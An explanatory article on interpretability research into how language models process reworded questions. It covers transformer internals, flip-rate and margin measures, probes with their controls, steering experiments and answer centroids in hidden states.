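# How language models interpret questions: what interpretability research can and cannot explain

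## From the words of a question to the first word of an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a language model to continue the text of the user's question one piece at a time, and that continuation is the answer. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the steps that lead from a particular question to its answer. Training produces those steps, encoded in billions of numerical weights, and interpretability research tries to recover them.

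A model's answer to a question sometimes depends on how the question is phrased. For example, "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and its rewording, "What continent is Kenya in?", have the same answer, so if a model answers them differently (a flip), at least one of its answers is wrong. "Which continent is China located in?" shares more words with the original question than the rewording does, but it has a different answer. To get all three right, a model has to change its answer when "China" replaces "Kenya" but not when "located" is dropped.

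These questions come from Wei, Fang and colleagues' *From Parameters to Answers* (2026). The researchers gave a model each question in a separate prompt, with the line "Answer with only the continent name." underneath, and measured how the request and the answer develop from layer to layer. For these questions they used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which is small (36 layers) but has all the standard parts.

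### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network, from the text of the prompt to a probability for each possible next token. The model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. A fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. A country's name may be one token or several, so swapping one country for another can change the number of tokens in the input.

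Before the tokenizer runs, other software wraps the question in a chat template, a set of markers that label the user's turn and then open the assistant's. The last token of the input therefore belongs to the template and comes after the user's last word. Wei and colleagues call its place the question-end position, and the model's answer starts from there. Because this token is the same for every question, any information there about Kenya or continents must have come from earlier tokens.

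The first step inside the network is a lookup: each token's number selects a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector at every token position, known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of describing transformers, the family of networks to which nearly all current language models belong. Each layer computes an update from the running vectors and adds it back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this:

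$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The value of the stream at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Because every update is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks added. Researchers can therefore split it into the contributions of individual components. What a later component adds still depends on what earlier ones added, so the contributions are not independent.

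Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Each layer has several, working in parallel. For the current position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$; for each position $t'$ up to and including the current one, it computes a key $k_{t'}$ and a value $v_{t'}$. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the head writes a weighted average of the values into the stream:

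$$a_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix fixed by training. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from (the weights $a$) is separate from what it copies (the values).

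The condition $t' \le t$ means that information flows only forwards. In "Which continent is Kenya located in?", the vector at "Kenya" can draw on "Which continent is" but not on "located in". The Kenya and China questions therefore produce exactly the same vectors at every position before the country's name, and any difference between the two runs starts at that name. A question is harder to compare with its rewording, because changing "Which" to "What" can slightly change every later vector, and dropping "located" shifts the positions of the words after it.

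The other half of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ expands the vector into a much longer one, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original size. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons. Researchers attribute much of a model's factual recall to MLPs, so they are a natural place to look for the link between Kenya and Africa. Attention carries the result to the position where the answer will start.

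After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. If "Africa" and "Asia" are single tokens with logits $z$ and unembedding vectors $u$, and $h$ is the rescaled final vector, then

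$$\log P(\text{Africa}) - \log P(\text{Asia}) = z_{\text{Africa}} - z_{\text{Asia}} = (u_{\text{Africa}} - u_{\text{Asia}}) \cdot h$$

The quantity on the left is the margin between the two answers. It is a finer measure than the answer itself, because a rewording can cut the margin from large to tiny without causing a flip. (For answers that take several tokens, Wei and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens before subtracting.)

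The model then picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again. If the prompt includes "Answer with only the continent name.", the first token largely determines the answer. Without that instruction, the reply might begin "Kenya is located in", and the first token would reveal very little about the answer. Short-answer questions therefore suit the available tools. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

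### What "interpreting a question" can mean

No part of the forward pass is labeled "interpretation", so when researchers say that a model has interpreted a question in a particular way, they may mean any of four things.

The question includes a task, here "give the continent of a country", and a subject, Kenya. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the term function vector for a compact internal vector that represents a task apart from any particular input. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) separates subject and task in its account of factual questions. In this account, early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the requested relation travels to the final position, and attention then extracts the fact that fits.

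The words of a question also may not settle what the asker wants. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a person who announces that they have finished a birdhouse. The announcement can be worded identically whether the person hopes for admiration or criticism, and the reader can tell which only from an earlier sentence. In the Kenya prompt, the closing instruction plays this role by showing that the asker wants only a name.

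Finally there is the answer as it forms. Wei and colleagues call this content, meaning the knowledge that supports the answer (for Kenya, the association with Africa), and they distinguish it from routing, which is information that directs later layers to the place where the knowledge is. Small changes to the Kenya prompt move these four things separately:

| Change to the prompt | Task | Subject | What the asker wants | Answer |
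|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What continent is Kenya in?" | same | same | same | same |
| China in place of Kenya | same | new | same | new |
| Nigeria in place of Kenya | same | new | same | same |
| Capital in place of continent | new | same | same | new |
| No instruction to give only the name | same | same | new | same, perhaps inside a sentence |

In the China row, the answer differs from Kenya's as well as the subject (and the name's spelling and tokens), so subtracting the China question's hidden state from the Kenya question's mixes these changes together. Comparing Kenya with Nigeria holds the answer fixed. When the model's answer changes between two wordings of the same question, the cause is also ambiguous. The model may have misidentified the task or the subject, or it may have identified both correctly but recalled the fact incorrectly.

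These four categories are the researchers' own, and a trained network may not keep them separate. Barez and colleagues allow that some of a network's internal concepts may have no natural human description.

### Three senses of "why"

Suppose a model answered "Africa" to one wording and "Asia" to the other. Someone who asks why might want to know which words made the difference, which internal states carried the effect to the output, or what in the training data led the model to behave this way. Three largely separate literatures address these questions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these literatures share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute the model's behavior to.

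The simplest technique is to change something and measure the effect. Researchers test a word by deleting or replacing it and measuring how the margin changes, though doing this one word at a time misses cases where two words matter only in combination. They test an internal state by keeping the words the same and altering the vector at a chosen layer and position. They test a training document by removing it from the training set, retraining the model and comparing the two models. Repeating that for every document would take too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead, often from gradients, which measure how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights.

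Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the others. If deleting "located" changes the margin substantially, then the word matters, but the deletion does not show what the model did with it. Finding the exact hidden state that carried the effect would still not explain why training produced such a state.

### Information that is there and information that is used

Information is readable from a hidden state if some procedure can recover it, and it is used if changing it there changes what the model does next. To test whether information is readable, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a property, such as which country the question names. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probes show whether information is readable, not whether the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) opens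 with the same warning, and most disputes over the evidence about reworded questions are about this distinction.

The formula for the margin shows that a vector can hold information that doesn't affect the answer. At the last step, the choice between "Africa" and "Asia" depends only on the final vector's component along a single direction, $u_{\text{Africa}} - u_{\text{Asia}}$. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It might also hold the language of the question, its politeness and the first letter of the country's name, and a probe might recover all of these perfectly. To the extent that they lie at right angles to that one direction, they don't affect the margin. The distinction is less clear-cut earlier in the network, because many later components still have to process the vector and each responds to different directions. But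 Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a component writes into the stream stays there until another component removes it, so we should expect some information to remain after the model has finished using it.

A state can also affect the answer even when a simple probe can decode little from it, for instance because the information is in a form the probe cannot detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and the reverse, where decodable information has little effect on the output, in image models that count objects. For questions, the most important case is the one Kwon describes, where a model represents what the asker wants but replies as if it did not.

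Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from a hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes. A big enough change to a hidden state will damage almost any answer, whatever information it removes, so a fair test compares the intended change with random changes of the same size. It also matters whether the altered state resembles one that a real question would produce.

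### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as mentions of African countries. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must predict the concept and also be causally relevant to it, meaning that the model uses the feature. They concede that many of the features researchers extract may not meet the causal requirement.

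Single neurons would be the most convenient features, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so that each neuron takes part in many features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training a second network whose units are easier to interpret and studying that network instead.

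Superposition is still a hypothesis, and as of late 2026 it is disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied the classic examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That weakens the case against studying neurons directly, but whole computations can still involve many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that the number of neurons a model needs for each token increases with the model's size.

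A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given computation. Some researchers use the word for the parts that suffice for a whole set of questions, such as a few hundred questions about countries and continents. Others use it for a trace of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. The difference matters for reworded questions. A circuit fitted to a mixture of wordings can work well on average, so researchers may miss that one wording depends on other parts of the network. A circuit traced for "Which continent is Kenya located in?" covers only that wording, and researchers have to trace "What continent is Kenya in?" separately.

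## Asking the same thing in different words: what output tests show

The simplest way to study how a model interprets a question is to ask it, ask it again in other words and compare the answers. This requires only the model's outputs, so it works even on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

### Building a fair test

The two questions have to mean the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took factual questions from the benchmarks SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reword each question several times, either by changing its structure (reordering clauses, swapping in a synonym) or by adopting a tone such as formal or casual. They threw out rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the questions in each remaining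 pair asked for the same thing, and a second model checked that each implied the other. Finally, five people judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

The next problem is sampling noise. Chat models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by having the models always pick the most probable token. The alternative is to measure the noise. For answers on a numerical scale, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) defines two standard deviations for each model and question:

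$$\sigma_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{10}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \mathrm{std}(r'_1, \dots, r'_{30})$$

The $r$ are answers to one wording with ten random seeds, and the $r'$ are answers to 30 wordings with the randomness turned off. If $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is no larger than $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, asking again in the same words would have changed the answer about as much as rewording did.

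Scoring can also make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the grading method. Rigid answer matching, for instance, marks a correct synonym as wrong. The variation shrank substantially when a language model did the grading. Faghih and colleagues used a panel of four language models to grade factual answers and treated equal numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to their results.

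### Flip rate and margin difference

The flip rate is the share of question pairs on which the model's answer changes. If $a(q)$ is the answer to question $q$ and $q'$ is its rewording, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a(q_i) \neq a(q'_i)\right]$$

The margin difference is the change in the margin between two chosen answers, $m(q') - m(q)$. Here are invented numbers for two models that answer the Kenya question in both wordings:

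| | P(Africa) | P(Asia) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, original | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.58 |
| Model 1, reworded | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Model 2, original | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Model 2, reworded | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Rewording the question lowers Model 1's margin by 3.89 without changing its answer, while a drop of only 0.09 flips Model 2's answer. The flip rate counts only Model 2, although Model 1's margin moved more than forty times as far. Turning off the randomness makes this worse in one respect, because even a tiny change that takes a model past a tie then flips its answer every time.

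Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a shift in answer probabilities that changed almost none of the model's answers. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped all the gendered words. Making a biography female lowered the margin for "professor" by about 0.5. But the margins had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so hardly any crossed zero, and the swap flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than ordinary rewordings did. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measures that use the answer probabilities, where the developer makes them available.

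A model is more likely to flip its answer when it is close to a tie between answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges in which a user pushes back on an answer, using eleven frontier models. The effects of pushback were several times larger near a model's decision boundary, but questions on which the models were certain still made up about half of the most affected cases. Pushback puts more pressure on a model than rewording does, so these proportions may not apply to reworded questions.

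A flip rate also doesn't show whether the answers got worse. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of questions under one type of prompt change, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8. More of Qwen's flips were from one wrong answer to another.

### How much wording changes short answers

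Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, two Llama models and seven Qwen models. The newest of the OpenAI models is GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. For each question they found the most common result across the wordings, and they counted a mismatch when the original wording gave a different one. These are their results for GPT-4.1, in percent:

| Benchmark | Right on original wording | Right by majority of wordings | Mismatch | Right on every wording |
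|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 4.9 | 84.6 |

Accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The majority answer overturned 11.3% of the originally right answers (4.3% of all questions) and corrected 7.2% of the rest (4.4% of all questions). Across the 13 models, accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, while mismatch reached 23%.

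That headline figure needs care because results on the factual benchmarks can be right, wrong or "not attempted", so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another also counts as a mismatch. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, but it was right on only 1.1% of the original questions and 0.6% by majority. At least 20 of those 21.8 points must therefore be moves between answering wrongly and not answering. The measure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, since both count as "wrong". The maths results are easier to interpret because each is either right or wrong. The highest mismatch rate there was also 23%, from the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on MATH-500.

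Larger models were more consistent. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B to 4.1% for the 32B version. Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering made them more consistent on average, but on SimpleQA it raised the mismatch rate for four of the six. This may be because reasoning can catch arithmetic mistakes but can't supply obscure facts the model doesn't know.

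Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one wording of a question as strong evidence that a model has the knowledge and sometimes fails to retrieve it. To make use of this knowledge, they had seven models write their own rewordings before answering SimpleQA questions. Six of the seven got more right, among them GPT-3.5, whose right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%. But its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. At least part of the gain may come from guessing more.

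The results above concern ordinary rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to search for rewordings that keep the meaning but cause a wrong answer. The model was trained against only the small Qwen2.5-3B, yet its rewordings also caused errors in larger models. Those models failed less often on a single rewording but still had failures when the researchers counted the worst of five. A model can thus be fairly stable on typical wordings even if a few others reliably cause it to answer wrongly.

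### Instructions and open-ended replies

Older work mostly reworded a task's instructions rather than its individual questions. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared nearly identical instructions that produced large performance differences in OpenAI models of the time, and 26 of the 40 differences were statistically significant.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, did this on a larger scale, with 120 tasks and five open models from the spring of 2024. They applied 26 kinds of linguistic change to each instruction and measured the change in the task score. Changes of vocabulary gave the largest median gain, 1.26%, followed by changes of syntax at 1.19%. Changes of morphology, such as a different modal verb, sometimes had large effects, but in inconsistent directions. On summarisation, they raised the score of Command R+, the largest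 of the five models, by 23.6% and lowered that of LLaMA 3 8B by 16.4%. So no kind of rewording consistently helps or harms language models, at least those of that generation.

Rewording seems to have a much smaller effect on replies to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 42 models 30 requests in five wordings each and collected 20 replies to each wording. They turned every reply into a vector with an embedding model and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to different wordings of the same request. Randomly paired replies from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor involving time, Llama-3.1-8B compared time to a river for all five wordings.

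A drop of 0.04 in similarity is compatible with mismatch rates above 10%, because the similarity score mostly reflects topic and style. Jiang and colleagues' examples include two summaries of the Nissan R390, a racing car. One describes a Le Mans car with a 3.5-litre V8 engine and the other a rally car with a 2.6-litre inline-six. Their similarity is 0.855, higher than the average for replies to the same wording. Changing "Africa" to "Asia" in a paragraph about Kenya could easily have little effect on the score. The modest median gains in the 120-task study are also compatible with large effects on individual tasks, since the median can be small when those effects go in opposite directions.

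When open-ended questions call for a short answer, wording matters more. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), four models answered five survey questions, such as what the most important problem is, 200 times per condition. Drawing from ten rewordings instead of using one fixed prompt raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, by 1.01 nats on average, equivalent to having 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.02 nats. The increase was largest where the fixed prompt had produced the least variety, so a model that seems to have a settled opinion may be consistent only when the question is phrased one way.

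### Nearly the same words, a different question

A model could pass every rewording test by ignoring the details of the wording, so researchers also need pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings. On these pairs, the model is wrong if its answer doesn't flip. The Kenya and China questions are one such pair. Negation provides others. Wahle (2025) points out in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that dropping "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning while leaving almost every word in place.

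Altered riddles are a harder test. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead and the surgeon is described as the boy's father, there is nothing left to solve, but a model that relies on the riddle's resemblance to the original may still answer "the mother".

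Adding an irrelevant clause tests the reverse, because it changes the text but should not change the answer. Suppose Ali picks 40 apples and sells 15, five of which were green. How many does he have left? The answer is 25 whether or not the problem mentions the green ones, but a model that subtracts every number after the first will output 20. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2024 study, GSM-Symbolic, in which clauses like this caused large changes in performance, though the models tested are now old.

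Yang and colleagues measured how well two Llama models tell such cases apart. They took 100 descriptions of patients, swapped the gendered words and asked "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%. When the descriptions were reworded by altering a similar share of the tokens, those figures were about 3% and 0%. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect. Both models therefore responded mainly to the words that mattered. If every description gave the patient's gender, the smaller model missed about one swap in eight.

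When the questions did not ask about gender directly, however, swapping gender changed the answers about as often as rewording did. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time after a gender swap and 14.1% of the time after the researchers reworded a single sentence. Any change of meaning also changes the wording, so the 14.9% alone is not enough to show gender bias. Checking against sampling noise does not rule out an effect of wording either. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical study, the differences in 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded the noise, but 12 of those 14 disappeared once the team compared them with rewordings.

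### Are the rewordings really equivalent?

All these results depend on the rewordings meaning the same thing, and exact equivalents are rare. Wahle notes that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" match only if the club is a nightclub. Some of the gains in the 120-task study also came from rewordings that differed in meaning. An instruction to determine how people feel about a text worked badly, and the improved version asked whether the sentiment was "positive, negative, or neutral". A model should do better with the improved version because it lists the permitted answers.

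Faghih and colleagues tested this objection on GSM8K by keeping only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Qwen-3 0.6B's rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty rewordings may account for a third to a half of the stronger models' mismatches, but they do not explain the small models' inconsistency.

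The share of questions that a model gets right in every wording is much more vulnerable to faulty rewordings, because one is enough to spoil a set. On GSM8K, human judges agreed with the original filter on 92.4% of pairs. If the remaining 7.6% were all faulty rewordings and were spread at random, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen-3 models from 4B upwards solved at least 93% of the MATH-500 problems in every wording, but only 71% to 74% of the much easier GSM8K problems. Rewordings that lost a number or a condition seem a likelier cause of this difference than models being so much less stable on primary-school arithmetic. However, Faghih and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst wordings stayed large under the stricter filter.

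The objection is weakest for factual questions. Human judges agreed with the filter on 97% of SimpleQA pairs, and the correct answer, such as the date of an event, doesn't depend on whether the question is polite or casual. The objection is much stronger for open-ended requests, because different phrasings can reasonably call for different replies.

### Where the answers stop being informative

Matching answers do not show that a model treated two questions alike. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on the same problems in seven languages. Even when a model answered correctly in both languages, its reasoning steps matched only moderately in content, with average scores of 0.50 to 0.63 on a scale where unrelated sentences score 0 and direct translations score 1. Reasoning was more similar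 between two English rewordings of a problem than between English and another language, but in both comparisons whole replies looked more alike than their individual steps. Sun and colleagues stress that written reasoning may differ from the computation inside the network, so their result applies only to the text the models wrote.

Flips in a model's answer are just as ambiguous. Faghih and colleagues suggest that two wordings may land in different regions of the model's internal space and set off different retrieval paths, but they recorded only outputs. The same flips would appear if both wordings led to almost the same hidden state and the model was close to a tie between two answers. Researchers have to compare the hidden states to tell these explanations apart.

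## Probes and geometry: what hidden states reveal about a question

The simplest way to compare two wordings inside a model is to measure how similar their hidden states are. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) did this for paraphrased sentences, averaging each sentence's hidden states over its tokens to reduce the effect of word order. The paraphrases stayed similar through most of the network and clearly diverged only at the last layer. Random pairs of sentences had a similarity of 0 at every layer. But a similarity score combines everything two states have in common. The two Kenya questions might have similar states because both ask for a continent, both mention Kenya, or both are short questions about geography. Researchers use probes to look for one property at a time.

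### Training a probe and checking it

To train a probe, researchers run the model on some labelled prompts, save the hidden state at one layer and position (often the question-end position) and fit a classifier that predicts the label. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The prediction depends only on how far $h$ lies along the direction $w$, so the probe can do very little computation of its own. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an even simpler rule matched a trained probe at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, once the hidden states were reduced to between two and eight dimensions. The rule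 averages the states in each group and assigns each new state to the nearer average.

A probe's high accuracy means little without controls. A hidden state usually has more dimensions than the probe has training examples, so a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, but these may share giveaway words with the training examples. If every request for criticism contains "blunt", the probe may be detecting only that word. To guard against this, researchers can train the probe on some phrasings and test it on others.

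A bag-of-words baseline shows whether the precaution worked. This classifier uses only how often each word appears in a prompt. If it does as well as the probe on the same split, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model computed anything.

Researchers also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to measure the accuracy that chance produces, which can be well above 0.5. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes that scored at least 0.969 on some yes/no questions about cause and effect. Shuffling the labels lowered the score by only 0.30 to 0.36, which left it above 0.6. Failures need checking too, since a probe may fail simply because it had too little data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives a threshold for when such a failure is informative.

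### What the asker wants

Kwon applied these controls to the birdhouse messages. Both messages in a pair end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender first expresses pride in the birdhouse; in the other, the sender first asks for blunt criticism. Kwon wrote 120 messages, using eight phrasings of each opening and 60 objects, and recorded the hidden state at the question-end position in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The endings in each pair match word for word, so any difference between the two states must come from the openings.

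The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24 on phrasings left out of training. A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48, and no run with shuffled labels at those layers exceeded 0.61. Kwon also ran a deliberately leaky version, in which the openings contained distinctive words and no phrasings were held out. In that version, the probe already scored 1.00 at layer 6. The slower rise in the controlled version suggests that the model computes what the sender wants over many layers.

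On the original messages, probes scored 1.00 in all six models tested. They also scored 0.99 in two base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. But only the requests for criticism contained an instruction, so the probes might have detected the presence of an instruction. Kwon therefore added an instruction to the other messages, asking the reader simply to celebrate. The probes still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on four models, though the bag-of-words score rose to 0.69.

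The evidence is weaker when the sender implies a preference instead of stating it. Someone who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, and someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 on such messages, but a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.65. Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the Llama probe had probably learned to detect warmth, at least partly.

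The models' replies did not always reflect what the probes could decode. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it without offering feedback only 0.65 of the time. Kwon then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

The direction $\hat{w}$ came from a probe, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At layer 30 this raised the rate to 0.98. An explicit instruction in the prompt raised it to 0.93, while a vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45. These are the rates for all six models:

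| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Only the top three show a clear gap between what a probe can decode and how the model replies. The other three mostly gave recognition before steering, and steering made no clear difference.

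The steering result is also less specific than one would expect from the 0.98. Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback in 17 of 24 replies when Kwon steered it towards evaluation and in 3 when Kwon steered it towards recognition, a difference of 14. The best of 48 random directions of the same size produced a difference of 13. Steering towards recognition also suppressed feedback that senders had asked for. The share of these messages that got any feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12 on the two smaller Qwen models, and from 0.68 to 0.42 on Llama. On the Qwen models, the direction therefore behaved much like a switch for feedback, although Kwon argues that it isn't just that, because it lies almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it.

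In Kwon's experiments, steering along the difference between the two groups' average states at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, did not restore recognition. Neither did switching off late attention heads one at a time. Probes could distinguish senders who wanted support from those who wanted practical help (0.71 to 0.86, against 0.57 for bag-of-words), but steering along that direction did no better than steering at random. A test planned in advance to explain why only some models show the gap was inconclusive.

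### Where questions with the same answer end up

Kwon's probes concern what the asker wants. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, studied the answer as it forms, and included reworded questions. The study used 2,256 facts with 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages and sports), asked in up to three wordings each, and four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For every answer $a$ and every layer, Rana computed a centroid, the average hidden state at the end of the prompt:

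$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

$Q_a$ contains the questions that the model answered with $a$, rightly or wrongly. If a model places Kenya in Asia, the question about Kenya counts towards the centroid for Asia. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects. For questions about the other half, Rana measured how often the state lay nearest to the centroid of the model's answer.

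In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later peaked at 94%. It also jumped within a single layer in the other three models, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. The share was 6% to 8% when the answers were shuffled, and 11% to 18% for a baseline that used only the question's spelling. The jump was much smaller for sports, the only answers that are not names.

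After the jump, the centroids depend far more on the answer than on the question. Late in Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from plain questions identified the answers to reworded questions 94% of the time, as often as centroids built from all wordings. Centroids from one type of question, such as which country a person is a citizen of, identified the answers to other types, such as which country a film is from, 91% of the time. Removing the output directions of all the answers' names made no difference, so a centroid contains more than the signal that directly produces a particular word. Rana acknowledges that it might still be an earlier plan to say that word.

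Faghih and colleagues suggest that two wordings of a question may land in different regions of the model's internal space. Rana found that by the late layers, wordings that get the same answer mostly share a region, while those that get different answers mostly do not. But Rana sorted the states by the model's answer, so a change in answer would look the same whether the model had misread the question or recalled the wrong fact.

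Centroid distances do help identify wrong answers that were close to right. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of four option orders when the same question is multiple choice. About 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers were near misses. For these, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the jump, compared with fourth to eighth nearest for other wrong answers. Ranking answers by output probability separated near misses from other wrong answers about as well, so hidden states added little to the outputs for this purpose.

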